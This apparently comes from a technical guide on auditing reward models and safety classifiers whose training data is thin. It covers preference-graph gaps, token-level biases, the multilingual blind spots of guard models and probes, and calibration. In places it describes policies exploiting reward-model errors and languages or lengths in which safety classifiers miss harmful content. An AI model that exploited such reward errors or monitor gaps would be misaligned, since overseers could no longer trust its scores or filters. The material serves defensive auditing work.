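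Suppose people judge four responses to the question "What is fortawesome?" They prefer a clear answer to a vague one and a polite refusal to a curt one, but nobody compares an answer with a refusal. A reward model could score both answers above both refusals, or both refusals above both answers, and fit the judgments equally well.

| Response | Scores, set 1 | Scores, set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answer | 2 | 2 |
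| Vague answer | 0 | 0 |
| Polite refusal | −1 | 7 |
| Curt refusal | −3 | 5 |

In both sets, the preferred response leads by 2 in each comparison, so the loss is 0.127 per comparison. But set 1 ranks both answers above both refusals, while set 2 ranks them below. Adding any other constant to the scores of the two refusals would also leave the loss unchanged. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) gives the general rule that without comparisons between two groups, there is no basis for ranking one against the other.

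A single judgment that the clear answer beats the polite refusal would add about 5 to the loss for set 2 and only 0.05 to the loss for set 1. But if answers win every such comparison, the loss keeps falling as the score gap between answers and refusals grows, so no finite gap is best. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) points out that the size of the gap then depends mainly on the extra penalty the developer uses to keep scores small. The comparisons can determine all the scores only if each group wins at least once against the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) calls this a strongly connected comparison graph.

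Many preference datasets fail a literal reading of this condition everywhere, because they contain only one pair of responses per prompt. Reward models still work because one function scores every response, so what the model learns from one pair carries over to others. If it learns from the answers that informative text deserves a higher score, it may rank both refusals below them without seeing an answer compared with a refusal. Li and Xu show that shared features can link groups in this way when the score is a weighted sum of known features. But if the model also has a feature that is the same for every refusal and absent from every answer, comparisons within each group never adjust that feature's weight, which stays near its starting value. The features the backbone learned in pretraining and the starting weights of the head can therefore determine which group scores higher.

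An auditor should look for missing comparisons between kinds of response, such as answers and refusals, rather than between individual texts. Differences in reward between prompts matter less, because adding 10 to the score of every response to one question doesn't change which response scores highest.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten public reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and ranked highly on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Each was built on a version of Gemma 2 or Llama 3, which have vocabularies of about 256,000 and 128,000 tokens respectively.

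Two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data gave quite different scores. The one built on Gemma gave some of its highest scores to forms of "love" and "wonder", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest and gave many of its lowest scores to bits of code such as ".assertFalse". Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

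The models also ranked ordinary things differently. Christian and colleagues had them score about 7,500 people, objects and ideas from Wikipedia. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, averaged 0.55 between two reward models, so two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way on average.

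Christian and colleagues also report that reward models overvalue common words. They counted how many models gave significantly higher scores to more frequent English words, before and after adjusting for how positive or negative each word is.

| Prompt asks for | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
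| The worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Positive words tend to be common, which seems to explain much of the effect for "best". The effect for "worst" is harder to dismiss.

Undertrained tokens probably explain little of this. The frequencies came from written and spoken English, so they don't cover Reddit usernames or leftover fragments. The study didn't test undertrained tokens separately, but a rough calculation gives an upper limit on their effect. The 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B are about 0.4% of its vocabulary, so fewer than 1% of token pairs include one. Reversing the order of every such pair would change τ by less than 0.02.

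Each of these tokens could still get a misleading score. If their embeddings are nearly identical, their scores should be too, whatever the words mean. Two of the ten reward models use a version of Llama 3 8B as their backbone, so a researcher could look up the 556 tokens in those models' results. As in the prompt tests, the researcher could compare them with well-trained tokens of similar length and script, and with the same text cut into smaller tokens.

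Preference training is unlikely to repair these tokens. A hundred thousand preference pairs may not contain a particular username, and if the developer uses adapters with frozen embeddings, the embeddings stay the same even for tokens that do appear.

### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the difference between "love" and "freedom", using lists of words that psychologists associate with "agency" (such as "success" and "freedom") and "communion" (such as "love" and "family"). On 27 prompts that asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. On 27 prompts that asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.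 The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words, even before instruction training.

To rule out differences in preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first 4,000 steps, then levelled off about a third of the way through training but never closed.

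Training on more preference pairs reduced the difference between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma. In runs of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, it largely disappeared at around 100,000. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both at that size, favouring communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a large gap, but their developer had added a penalty that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text, which may preserve its values too.

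We would expect these results from the four-response example if few pairs compare agency with communion, but nobody counted such pairs, so that explanation is unproven. The researchers also used small adapters and a low learning rate, which may have kept the models close to their starting points even where the data were plentiful.

### Changing the text but not the better answer

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for weak spots by changing prompts or responses in ways that shouldn't affect which response is better. It calculates the reward model's confidence in the preferred response, σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), before and after the change, then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. If confidence falls by 0.06 on average and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.12, the effect size is 0.5.

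Comparing each pair with its own altered copy removes differences in difficulty between pairs. To check whether the drop could be due to chance, the method randomly flips the signs of the individual drops many times, and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. If that happens c times in B attempts, the p-value is

(c + 1) / (B + 1).

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of change to the input. Five affect the prompt: emphasis marks, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link, and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting.

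They report that 21 of the 26 models failed on the chat portion of the RM-Bench benchmark. Their detailed results don't quite match this figure, with 22 models showing at least one significant drop and 15 showing significant drops for both altered prompts and altered responses. Chance still can't explain the overall pattern, since about 13 of the 260 tests would be significant at the 5% level by luck, and more than 100 were.

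Translation caused a significant drop in all 22 models, synonyms in 20, and typing errors in the prompt in only 11. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

A drop in confidence can leave the ranking unchanged, as a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 does. Translating two responses or swapping their words may also reduce a real difference in quality. And the test can't show whether the preference data or the backbone caused a drop. Skywork trained one reward model on Gemma 2 27B and another on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same preference pairs. The Gemma-based model had no significant drops, while the Llama-based model had significant drops for eight of the ten changes. The larger backbone evidently compensated better for whatever the preference data lacked.

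To see whether these weaknesses affect training, Zang and colleagues used ten of the reward models to train chat models with ordinary text and with altered text. Reward models with larger drops produced chat models that were harmed more by the alterations (rank correlation −0.88). The ten were chosen as five low-risk and five high-risk models, so the correlation would probably be weaker in a random sample.

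Reward models also do poorly when the prompt calls for an unusual style. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives each task four responses in different styles, and each response has a prompt that makes it the best choice. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits one reader, while a chatty explanation suits a teenager at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models chose the right response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that has learned one general idea of a good answer will fail this test however many pairs it was trained on.

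### Do ensembles reveal thin regions?

If the data don't determine a score, reward models trained separately on those data may disagree about it. Researchers therefore train ensembles, groups of models that differ in their random seeds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the seed to vary the starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the data, but gave every model the same backbone and training pairs. Such an ensemble can miss a region where data are thin if the shared backbone leads the models to give similar scores there.

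In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much a reward model's backbone matters. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two with different backbones each chose the best of 16 outputs from another model, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reward models with the same backbone agreed more, even about outputs that those with other backbones scored poorly. Agreement among reward models that share a backbone is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, though disagreement among them is still a useful warning.

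The auditor has to compare differences between scores, not the scores themselves. If one reward model scores two responses 5 and 3 and another scores them 105 and 103, the two models agree completely. Eisenstein and colleagues made raw scores comparable by adding a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centred on zero.

Reward models with different backbones can still share errors. In the same study, every member of some ensembles gave high scores to overlong summaries or to answers in a stock format, and training against those ensembles made such outputs more common.

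*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If five models all give a curt refusal a score of 5, its true quality might be 5, or it might be −3 with every model adding an error of 8. The scores are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as human judgments.

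Partly shared errors also reduce what extra members contribute. If J models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. Afrin and Shihab found that four models were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.56. At that level, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the researchers used another learned model as their measure of quality. Its mistakes look like errors that the whole ensemble shares.

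Ensembles help a little. In a test with school mathematics problems, averaging the scores of five reward models picked a correct answer from 32 candidates about 10% of the time, around 3 percentage points more often than the individual models did on average. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate, so the ensemble still failed on most of the problems it could have got right. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

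Varying the training pairs can reveal gaps that varying the seeds doesn't. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained scoring heads on a fixed backbone to prefer real image captions to altered copies. Two heads trained on separate halves of the alterations got almost the same benchmark score, but their scores for judging hallucinations differed by 6.4 points. An auditor could vary preference data in the same way, for example by training one head without refusals to see which scores change.

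### How training a policy finds the gaps

A reward model may score ordinary responses well and still cause trouble, because the model it helps to train (the policy) doesn't keep producing ordinary responses. In the standard method, the ideal result of training is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × r),

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Suppose the policy starts by giving the clear answer 69% of the time, the vague answer 30%, the polite refusal 0.9% and the curt refusal 0.1%. With β = 1, the two sets of scores from the earlier example lead to opposite behaviour.

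| | Refusals before training | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 1% | 0.06% |
| Set 2 | 1% | 65% |

The two reward models fit the preference data equally well. A test set with the same kinds of comparison couldn't reveal the difference between them, but training multiplies it.

Choosing the best of several outputs has a similar effect without further training. If 1% of the policy's outputs are refusals, the chance that 64 samples include at least one is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. Whenever they do, a refusal scores highest under set 2.

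Eisenstein and colleagues saw the shift when they trained a summarisation policy against one reward model. As training went on, the other reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's outputs. Agreement fell most steeply when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak. A stronger penalty slows the drift but doesn't correct any of the reward model's scores.

### Is this just distribution shift?

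Many researchers would give a simpler explanation. A reward model learns from one range of text, and its accuracy falls when the policy produces text outside that range, as happens with almost any machine learning model. They would see no need to talk about undertrained parts and would collect new preference data where the reward model fails.

There is good evidence for that remedy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, blame reward model failures partly on the limited coverage of preference data. Their method uses the reward model to steer a language model towards good responses that get low scores and bad ones that get high scores. They made such variants for 5% of the training pairs, added those the reward model scored wrongly to the training data with correct labels, and retrained the reward model. The retrained model was less affected on average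 by padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, and kept its accuracy on ordinary pairs.

Li and colleagues retrained their scoring head on the policy's own outputs, labeled by automatic checks. Choosing captions with the new head cut a measure of hallucination by 5.1 points compared with the original model's captions. But the head scored lower on every reward benchmark, so a developer who relied on benchmarks would have rejected it.

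The counterview is mostly right about reward models. Thin coverage and distribution shift are largely two descriptions of the same failure, and although researchers have identified untrained embeddings, no experiment has identified particular untrained weights in a reward model. But we can tell from the Bradley-Terry argument which new data will help. A few hundred comparisons of answers with refusals might close the gap between the two groups, which another million comparisons within the groups could leave as wide as before.

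Skewed data can also cause failures. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models give low scores to words for minority groups because those words appear so often in rejected responses. If so, collecting more data from the same source would make the problem worse.

### An audit in five steps

The first step needs only the preference data. The auditor labels each response by features such as language, length, format and whether it refuses, then counts how often each kind of response beat each of the others. Here is an invented example.

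| Preferred response | Beat prose | Beat code | Beat a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 40,000 | 3,000 | 900 |
| Code | 5,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Refusal | 700 | 0 | 1,500 |

Prose beat refusals in some comparisons and lost in others, so the data constrain the gap between their scores. The data include no direct comparisons of code with refusals. The two are linked only through prose, probably on prompts unrelated to programming, so the data only partly determine the model's choice between writing code and refusing. The auditor should repeat the count for each important language and subject, because a pair of response types with many comparisons overall may have none in one of them.

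The remaining steps test the trained model:

1. Score the full vocabulary on several short prompts, including some for which a negative word is the right answer. This takes one short run of the model per token. Look up the backbone's suspect tokens, and score their text again as smaller tokens.
2. Alter prompts and responses in ways that real users and policies do, and run the paired test. Correct for the number of tests, since ten at the 5% level give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent. Then check by hand that the better response is still better.
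3. Measure disagreement with models built on other backbones, using differences between scores for the same prompt. Concentrate on the empty and nearly empty cells in the table.
4. Collect the policy's own outputs at several points in training. For each prompt, pair an early output with a late one and ask people which is better, without telling them which is which.

For the last step, the reward model's predicted win rate for the late outputs is the average of σ(r_late − r_early). If this rate is 85% but people choose the late outputs only 55% of the time, the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model. About 400 judgments are enough to measure the human rate to within 5 percentage points. The developer can also add these judgments to the preference data to fill some of the gaps that the policy exploited.

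## Auditing safety classifiers where their labels are thin

A safety classifier may have a million training labels for short English chat messages and none for Telugu or long documents. Like missing comparisons in a reward model's preference data, these gaps don't show up in token counts. They are easiest to see in a classifier with a frozen backbone, where training adjusts only the head.

### Directions the labels never reach

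The frozen backbone turns each input into a vector of activations, h. A linear head then computes the probability that the input is harmful,

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are learned. If the backbone is the guarded model itself, researchers call the head a probe. Probes are cheap because they reuse features the model has already computed, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains.

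With the usual loss, the gradient for w is

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) hᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 if example i is harmful and 0 if not. This is a weighted sum of the training activations. If a direction is at right angles to all of them, the gradient has no component along it, so the head keeps its starting value there, apart from any weight decay. Two thousand examples span at most 2,000 directions. If the activations have 4,096 entries, at least 2,096 directions get no training.

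Suppose activations have only two entries, one large for English threats and the other large for Telugu threats, and every training example has zero in the second entry. A head whose weights start at zero might end up with w = (2, 0). Ignoring b, an English threat at (3, 0) gets a probability of 99.8%, but a Telugu threat at (0.2, 3) gets 60%, however large its second entry is. If the second weight had started at −0.5, the Telugu threat would get 25%.

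The argument holds for plain gradient descent. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) shows that Adam can find a very different solution, because it scales each entry of the gradient separately. When trained on one harmful example at (3, 1), gradient descent doesn't change the score of an input at (1, −3), because the two are at right angles. Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount and lowers that score, although no label supports the change. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that the result also depends on the choice of coordinates. With Adam, a changed weight therefore doesn't prove that the training was useful.

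Even when there are more labels than dimensions, the head gets very little training in any direction where the training activations have only tiny components.

Untrained directions matter only if the inputs a classifier receives in use depend on them. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a probe on activations with 3,584 entries, using 450 English prompts. Those prompts could train at most 450 directions, which left at least 3,134 untrained. The probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in Spanish and French.

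### When the backbone is trained too

Developers often train the backbone along with the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analysed this in a two-layer linear network. Training changes the features only for directions present in the training inputs, while the head adapts to the changed features. The head therefore no longer fits the features of unfamiliar inputs, which have not changed.

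They found the same pattern in image classifiers. Across ten tests, training the whole model instead of only the head raised average accuracy on familiar images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar images from 66% to 59%. Training the whole model did better on unfamiliar images when the original features were poor or the images differed little from the familiar ones. Real backbones aren't linear, so training can also move the activations of unfamiliar inputs in ways that weren't checked against any label.

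### Count the labels

The audit starts with a table of labels by language, topic, format and length. Here are a few rows from an invented one.

| Language and script | Topic | Format and length | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Threats | Short chat message | 9,000 | 11,000 |
| English | Fraud | Long email | 60 | 2,400 |
| Hindi, Devanagari script | Threats | Short chat message | 700 | 650 |
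| Hindi, Latin letters | Threats | Short chat message | 0 | 0 |
| Telugu | Fraud | Short chat message | 400 | 0 |

The Telugu row may be worse than an empty one. All its examples are labeled harmful, so the classifier can fit them by treating Telugu messages about money as fraud.

With 20 languages, ten topics, four formats and three lengths, the full table has 2,400 cells, and 100,000 labels would average only 42 per cell. It makes sense to count labels by two features at a time, then fill in the full table for the most important uses. The auditor should also record whether each label describes a prompt or a response, because, as *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) points out, a model can recognise a harmful request and safely refuse it.

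*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) tabulates labelled samples by language for a family of guard models that it describes as supporting 119 languages and dialects. Of more than 1.19 million samples, 27% are in Chinese and 22% in English. Eleven other named languages have between 2.5% and 10% each. The report gives 5.64% for all the rest, but its separate figures for prompts and responses add up to 4.64%, or about 55,000 samples. The Qwen team translated its data into 15 additional languages. If the originals were only in Chinese and English, about 100 of the 119 languages have no safety labels, and for those the guard models depend on what the backbone learned in pretraining.

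### Measure accuracy in each cell

Next, the auditor tests the classifier in each cell and records missed harm and false alarms separately. A perfect result proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that a trial didn't observe. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies within subgroups, so an auditor can use it on each cell separately.

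| Tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A service that receives a million harmful messages a month could pass 300 tests and still miss 10,000 of them.

The test cases also have to be independent. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used about 140 cases of implicit hate per language, written from only about 20 templates. If cases from the same template tend to pass or fail together, 140 passes may provide little more evidence than 20 independent ones.

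Comparing languages takes more data. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations, ten languages had the same true error rate of 10%. With 100 cases each, the highest and lowest measured rates still differed by 9.2 points on average. Reliably detecting one language that was 10 points worse took about 200 cases per language, and a 5-point difference took about 800.

The auditor should read the failures as well as count them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark that labels "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, so a classifier that sensibly allows the prompt is marked wrong.

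### Results across languages

Several recent studies compare languages on similar or identical content. The benchmark PolyGuardPrompts contains 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. On this benchmark, a guard model described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. About 284 responses per language are harmful, so chance can't explain the gap. The developers used failures on the benchmark as seeds for extra training data, so the scores are probably better than they would be on a new test.

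A safety classifier's average score can look respectable even when it misses most harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that about 96% of the prompts Llama Guard 3 flagged on PolyGuardPrompts were harmful, but that it caught only 58% of the harmful ones. On RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages, it caught 29%.

Sabadin and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on hateful text without slurs and on harmless text that resembles hate, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. Label counts predict accuracy poorly when their results are compared with the label table.

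| Language | Share of Qwen3Guard's labels | Implicit hate missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.6% | 24% | 23% |
| English | 21.9% | 9% | 26% |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 63% | 29% |
| German | 3.0% | 16% | 31% |
| Spanish | 2.7% | 9% | 31% |
| Dutch | Not listed | 10% | 25% |
| Hindi, Latin letters | Not listed | 77% | 20% |

Dutch has few or no labels, but the backbone presumably carries over what it learned from English and German. Arabic has more labels than German but a far higher miss rate. The Arabic labels may be the wrong kind, since Qwen3Guard's developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. Hindi in Latin letters is the least protected language in the table but has the lowest false-alarm rate, so an audit that measured only false alarms would rate it the best.

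The larger model helped more in some languages than in others. Sabadin and colleagues measured AUROC, the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the average AUROC in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81, but AUROC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells harm-detection systems based on a rival approach, though they tested only public models on public data.

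Balani and Panda's probe results depended heavily on which harmless prompts they used. The easy ones were ordinary instructions, while the hard ones came from XSTest, whose safe prompts are written to resemble dangerous requests.

| Language | AUROC, easy harmless prompts | AUROC, hard harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
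| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The prompts were machine translations, which may explain some of the drop. Balani and Panda translated them back into English and found that the Telugu and Vietnamese prompts matched the originals about equally well, although AUROC fell ten times as much for Telugu as for Vietnamese. But their similarity score measures character overlap, and a translation can lose the one word that makes a prompt dangerous without lowering that overlap much.

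### Results across domains

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 datasets containing 105,000 samples in total to train and test probes to detect harmful requests, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages. Fomin first tested the probes on new samples from the same datasets, then repeatedly left one dataset out of training and tested on it.

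| Backbone | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

One likely reason is that many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, like the one-sided Telugu cell, so a probe can do well on them by recognising the dataset. Another classifier identified the source dataset from the Llama model's activations with at least 86% accuracy. Removing the directions that best identified the dataset made the probe slightly worse on new datasets, so information about the dataset and information about harmfulness seem to overlap.

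Fomin also tested two public detectors with the same DeBERTa backbone. One caught 8% of the hidden instructions and flagged 4% of harmless prompts. The other caught nearly every attack but flagged 82% of harmless prompts. Since they share a backbone, the difference most likely comes from their training data and thresholds.

Other studies seem to disagree about how well probes generalise. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports accuracy above 98% on familiar data and drops of 15 to 99 points on unfamiliar data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports "robust generalization", with an average AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar datasets. That is close to the 0.912 that Fomin presents as a failure. Accuracy also depends on a threshold, while AUROC doesn't, so a probe can keep a good AUROC and still lose most of its accuracy.

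### Measure how far live inputs are from the training data

Test sets can't cover everything users send, but an auditor can measure distance without labels. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance from an input's activations to the average of each class,

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average for the safe or unsafe training examples, and Σ describes how the activations vary around those averages. It takes the smaller of the two distances and flags an input as unfamiliar if that exceeds a cut-off.

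With 2,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the training activations don't vary at all in more than half the directions, so Σ has no inverse. A common workaround ignores these untrained directions, so an input that is unusual only in them could look familiar. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ avoids this. The auditor can also measure the share of h that no combination of training activations can reproduce. In the two-entry example, this share is zero for the English threat and 99.8% for the Telugu one. For real inputs, the auditor needs to compare it with the share for familiar examples left out of training.

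An input far from the training data isn't always misclassified. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) describes a check from software security that measures each test input's average cosine distance to its nearest training examples, sorts the inputs into ten equal groups by distance, and computes accuracy in each. If accuracy falls beyond some distance, the developer can send live inputs past that point to human reviewers. If accuracy stays flat, the distance doesn't reflect what makes inputs difficult.

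### Check calibration on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is well calibrated if about 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibration can fail even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose harmful English prompts score 0.8 and 0.9 and harmless ones 0.2 and 0.3, while harmful Telugu prompts score 0.35 and 0.4 and harmless ones 0.05 and 0.1. AUROC is 1 in both languages, but a threshold of 0.5 misses all the harmful Telugu prompts.

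In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found a shift like this in three chat models. They derived a harmfulness direction from activations in ten well-resourced languages and tested it in 23. AUROC was above 0.85 in most of them, but scores in low-resource languages were lower overall. Resetting the threshold with one or two examples of each class in the new language often improved accuracy.

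Balani and Panda object that this study used obviously harmless prompts, which can make a weak signal look strong. Their results suggest that a new threshold could help in Telugu, where the AUROC on hard prompts was 0.79, but would do little in Amharic, where it was 0.56. The auditor should therefore measure AUROC using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones before recalibrating.

Thresholds also fail across datasets in a single language. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes kept a similar AUROC when applied to later versions of the model they were trained on. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

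### What dataset cartography can and can't find

Dataset cartography is a way to find problems in the labels themselves. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) record the probability a model assigns to each training example's correct label after every pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Here are three invented examples over five passes.

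| Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

Hard examples often have wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple detector of label errors on confidence scores and applied it to SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When they relabelled a sample by hand, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or unclear, compared with 4% of the others. Ambiguous examples were especially useful for training. A model trained on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning dataset, scored 87.6% on a separate test, compared with 86.0% for one trained on the whole dataset.

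For a safety classifier, the auditor can average both measures within each cell of the label table. If confidence is much lower for short Hindi messages than for short English ones, the classifier may need more Hindi labels, or the existing ones may be wrong. The auditor can use the hand check to tell which is the case.

A thin cell can also look well trained. The 400 Telugu fraud messages would probably be easy to learn, because the classifier only has to recognise the language and topic. A large model may also memorise a handful of examples within a few passes. Hindi threats in Latin letters wouldn't appear on the map, because the training data contain none. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that researchers can map held-out data by scoring them after each pass. This helps with the first two problems, but someone still has to collect and label examples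 of the Hindi threats.

### Audit the classifier's own vocabulary

A probe reads text through the guarded model's tokenizer, so the model's list of suspect tokens applies to the probe too. A separate classifier often has its own tokenizer and embeddings. The one in *CREST* (2025), for example, uses the multilingual model XLM-R and has labels in 13 languages, though it is meant to cover 100. If such a classifier guards gpt-oss, it may misread a string that gpt-oss reads correctly, because the string contains a token that is undertrained in XLM-R. Checking only gpt-oss's vocabulary would miss this problem.

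The auditor should therefore repeat the vocabulary counts and weight checks on the classifier's backbone, then compare the classifier's scores when each suspect token is kept whole and when it is split into smaller tokens, as for a reward model.

Training on safety labels is no more likely than training on preference pairs to have fixed the undertrained token. If the developer trained the whole backbone, the token's embedding may have barely changed even though the layers above it did.

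The tokenizer also determines how much text fits into the classifier. Balani and Panda found that Qwen2.5's tokenizer uses about eight tokens of Telugu for each word of the English original. A classifier with a similar tokenizer and a 512-token limit would process only the equivalent of about 60 English words of a Telugu message, and could miss anything harmful after that.

Probes avoid the mismatch between tokenizers, but they depend on the internal features of one version of the model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out. The auditor should repeat the accuracy and calibration checks after every model update, even if the tokenizer hasn't changed.

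## Repairing or blocking what the audit finds

The best repair for an undertrained token depends on how much of the system the developer can still change. This table lists the main options, starting with the one the developer has to use earliest.

| Repair | What the developer must be able to change | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the tokenizer | The tokenizer, before pretraining | Token counts and reachability |
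| Train further on chosen text | All or some of the weights | The whole model |
| Edit embeddings | A few rows of the weights | The edited tokens, including as output if embeddings are tied |
| Add a gated adapter | The weights and the software that runs the model | Prompts that switch the adapter on |
| Correct activations | The software that runs the model, layer by layer | The repaired tokens, general ability and speed |
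| Replace token IDs | The step between the tokenizer and the model | Real prompts with replaced tokens, in each language |
| Filter inputs | Only the text that reaches the model | Legitimate text that the filter blocks or alters |

### Hide bad tokens from the model

Before pretraining, the developer can remove a bad token from the vocabulary, but BPE may need it to build a good token. *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) solves this by keeping rare tokens in the tokenizer but hiding them from the model. The tokenizer applies all its merges, then splits any hidden token into the two tokens it was built from, repeating this until no hidden tokens remain. If "kar" is hidden in the earlier toy vocabulary, "karp" is still one token, while "kart" becomes "k", "ar" and "t".

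Shao fills the vocabulary places freed by hiding tokens by continuing BPE training until enough tokens occur often in the final text. Encoded text was 0.27% to 0.36% shorter than with standard BPE at the same vocabulary size. A hidden token can't be undertrained because it has no embedding, but the tokens that replace it can be if the text sample used to train the tokenizer doesn't match the model's training data.

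The tokenizer change by Sun and colleagues, which splits leftover fragments and merges the pieces again, does a similar job for a finished model. They also delete the fragments from the output layer, so the model can't write them. Across five models and six benchmarks, scores fell in 27 of 30 comparisons and stayed the same in two, and the only rise looks like a misprint. The drops were mostly half a point or less, so the change, which they call almost lossless, probably does lower scores slightly.

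### Train the rows, not the whole model

Further training addresses the cause directly, but the wrong examples can seriously damage the model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 examples of repeating a token.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| Programming, first attempt (HumanEval) | 12.9% | 0.9% |
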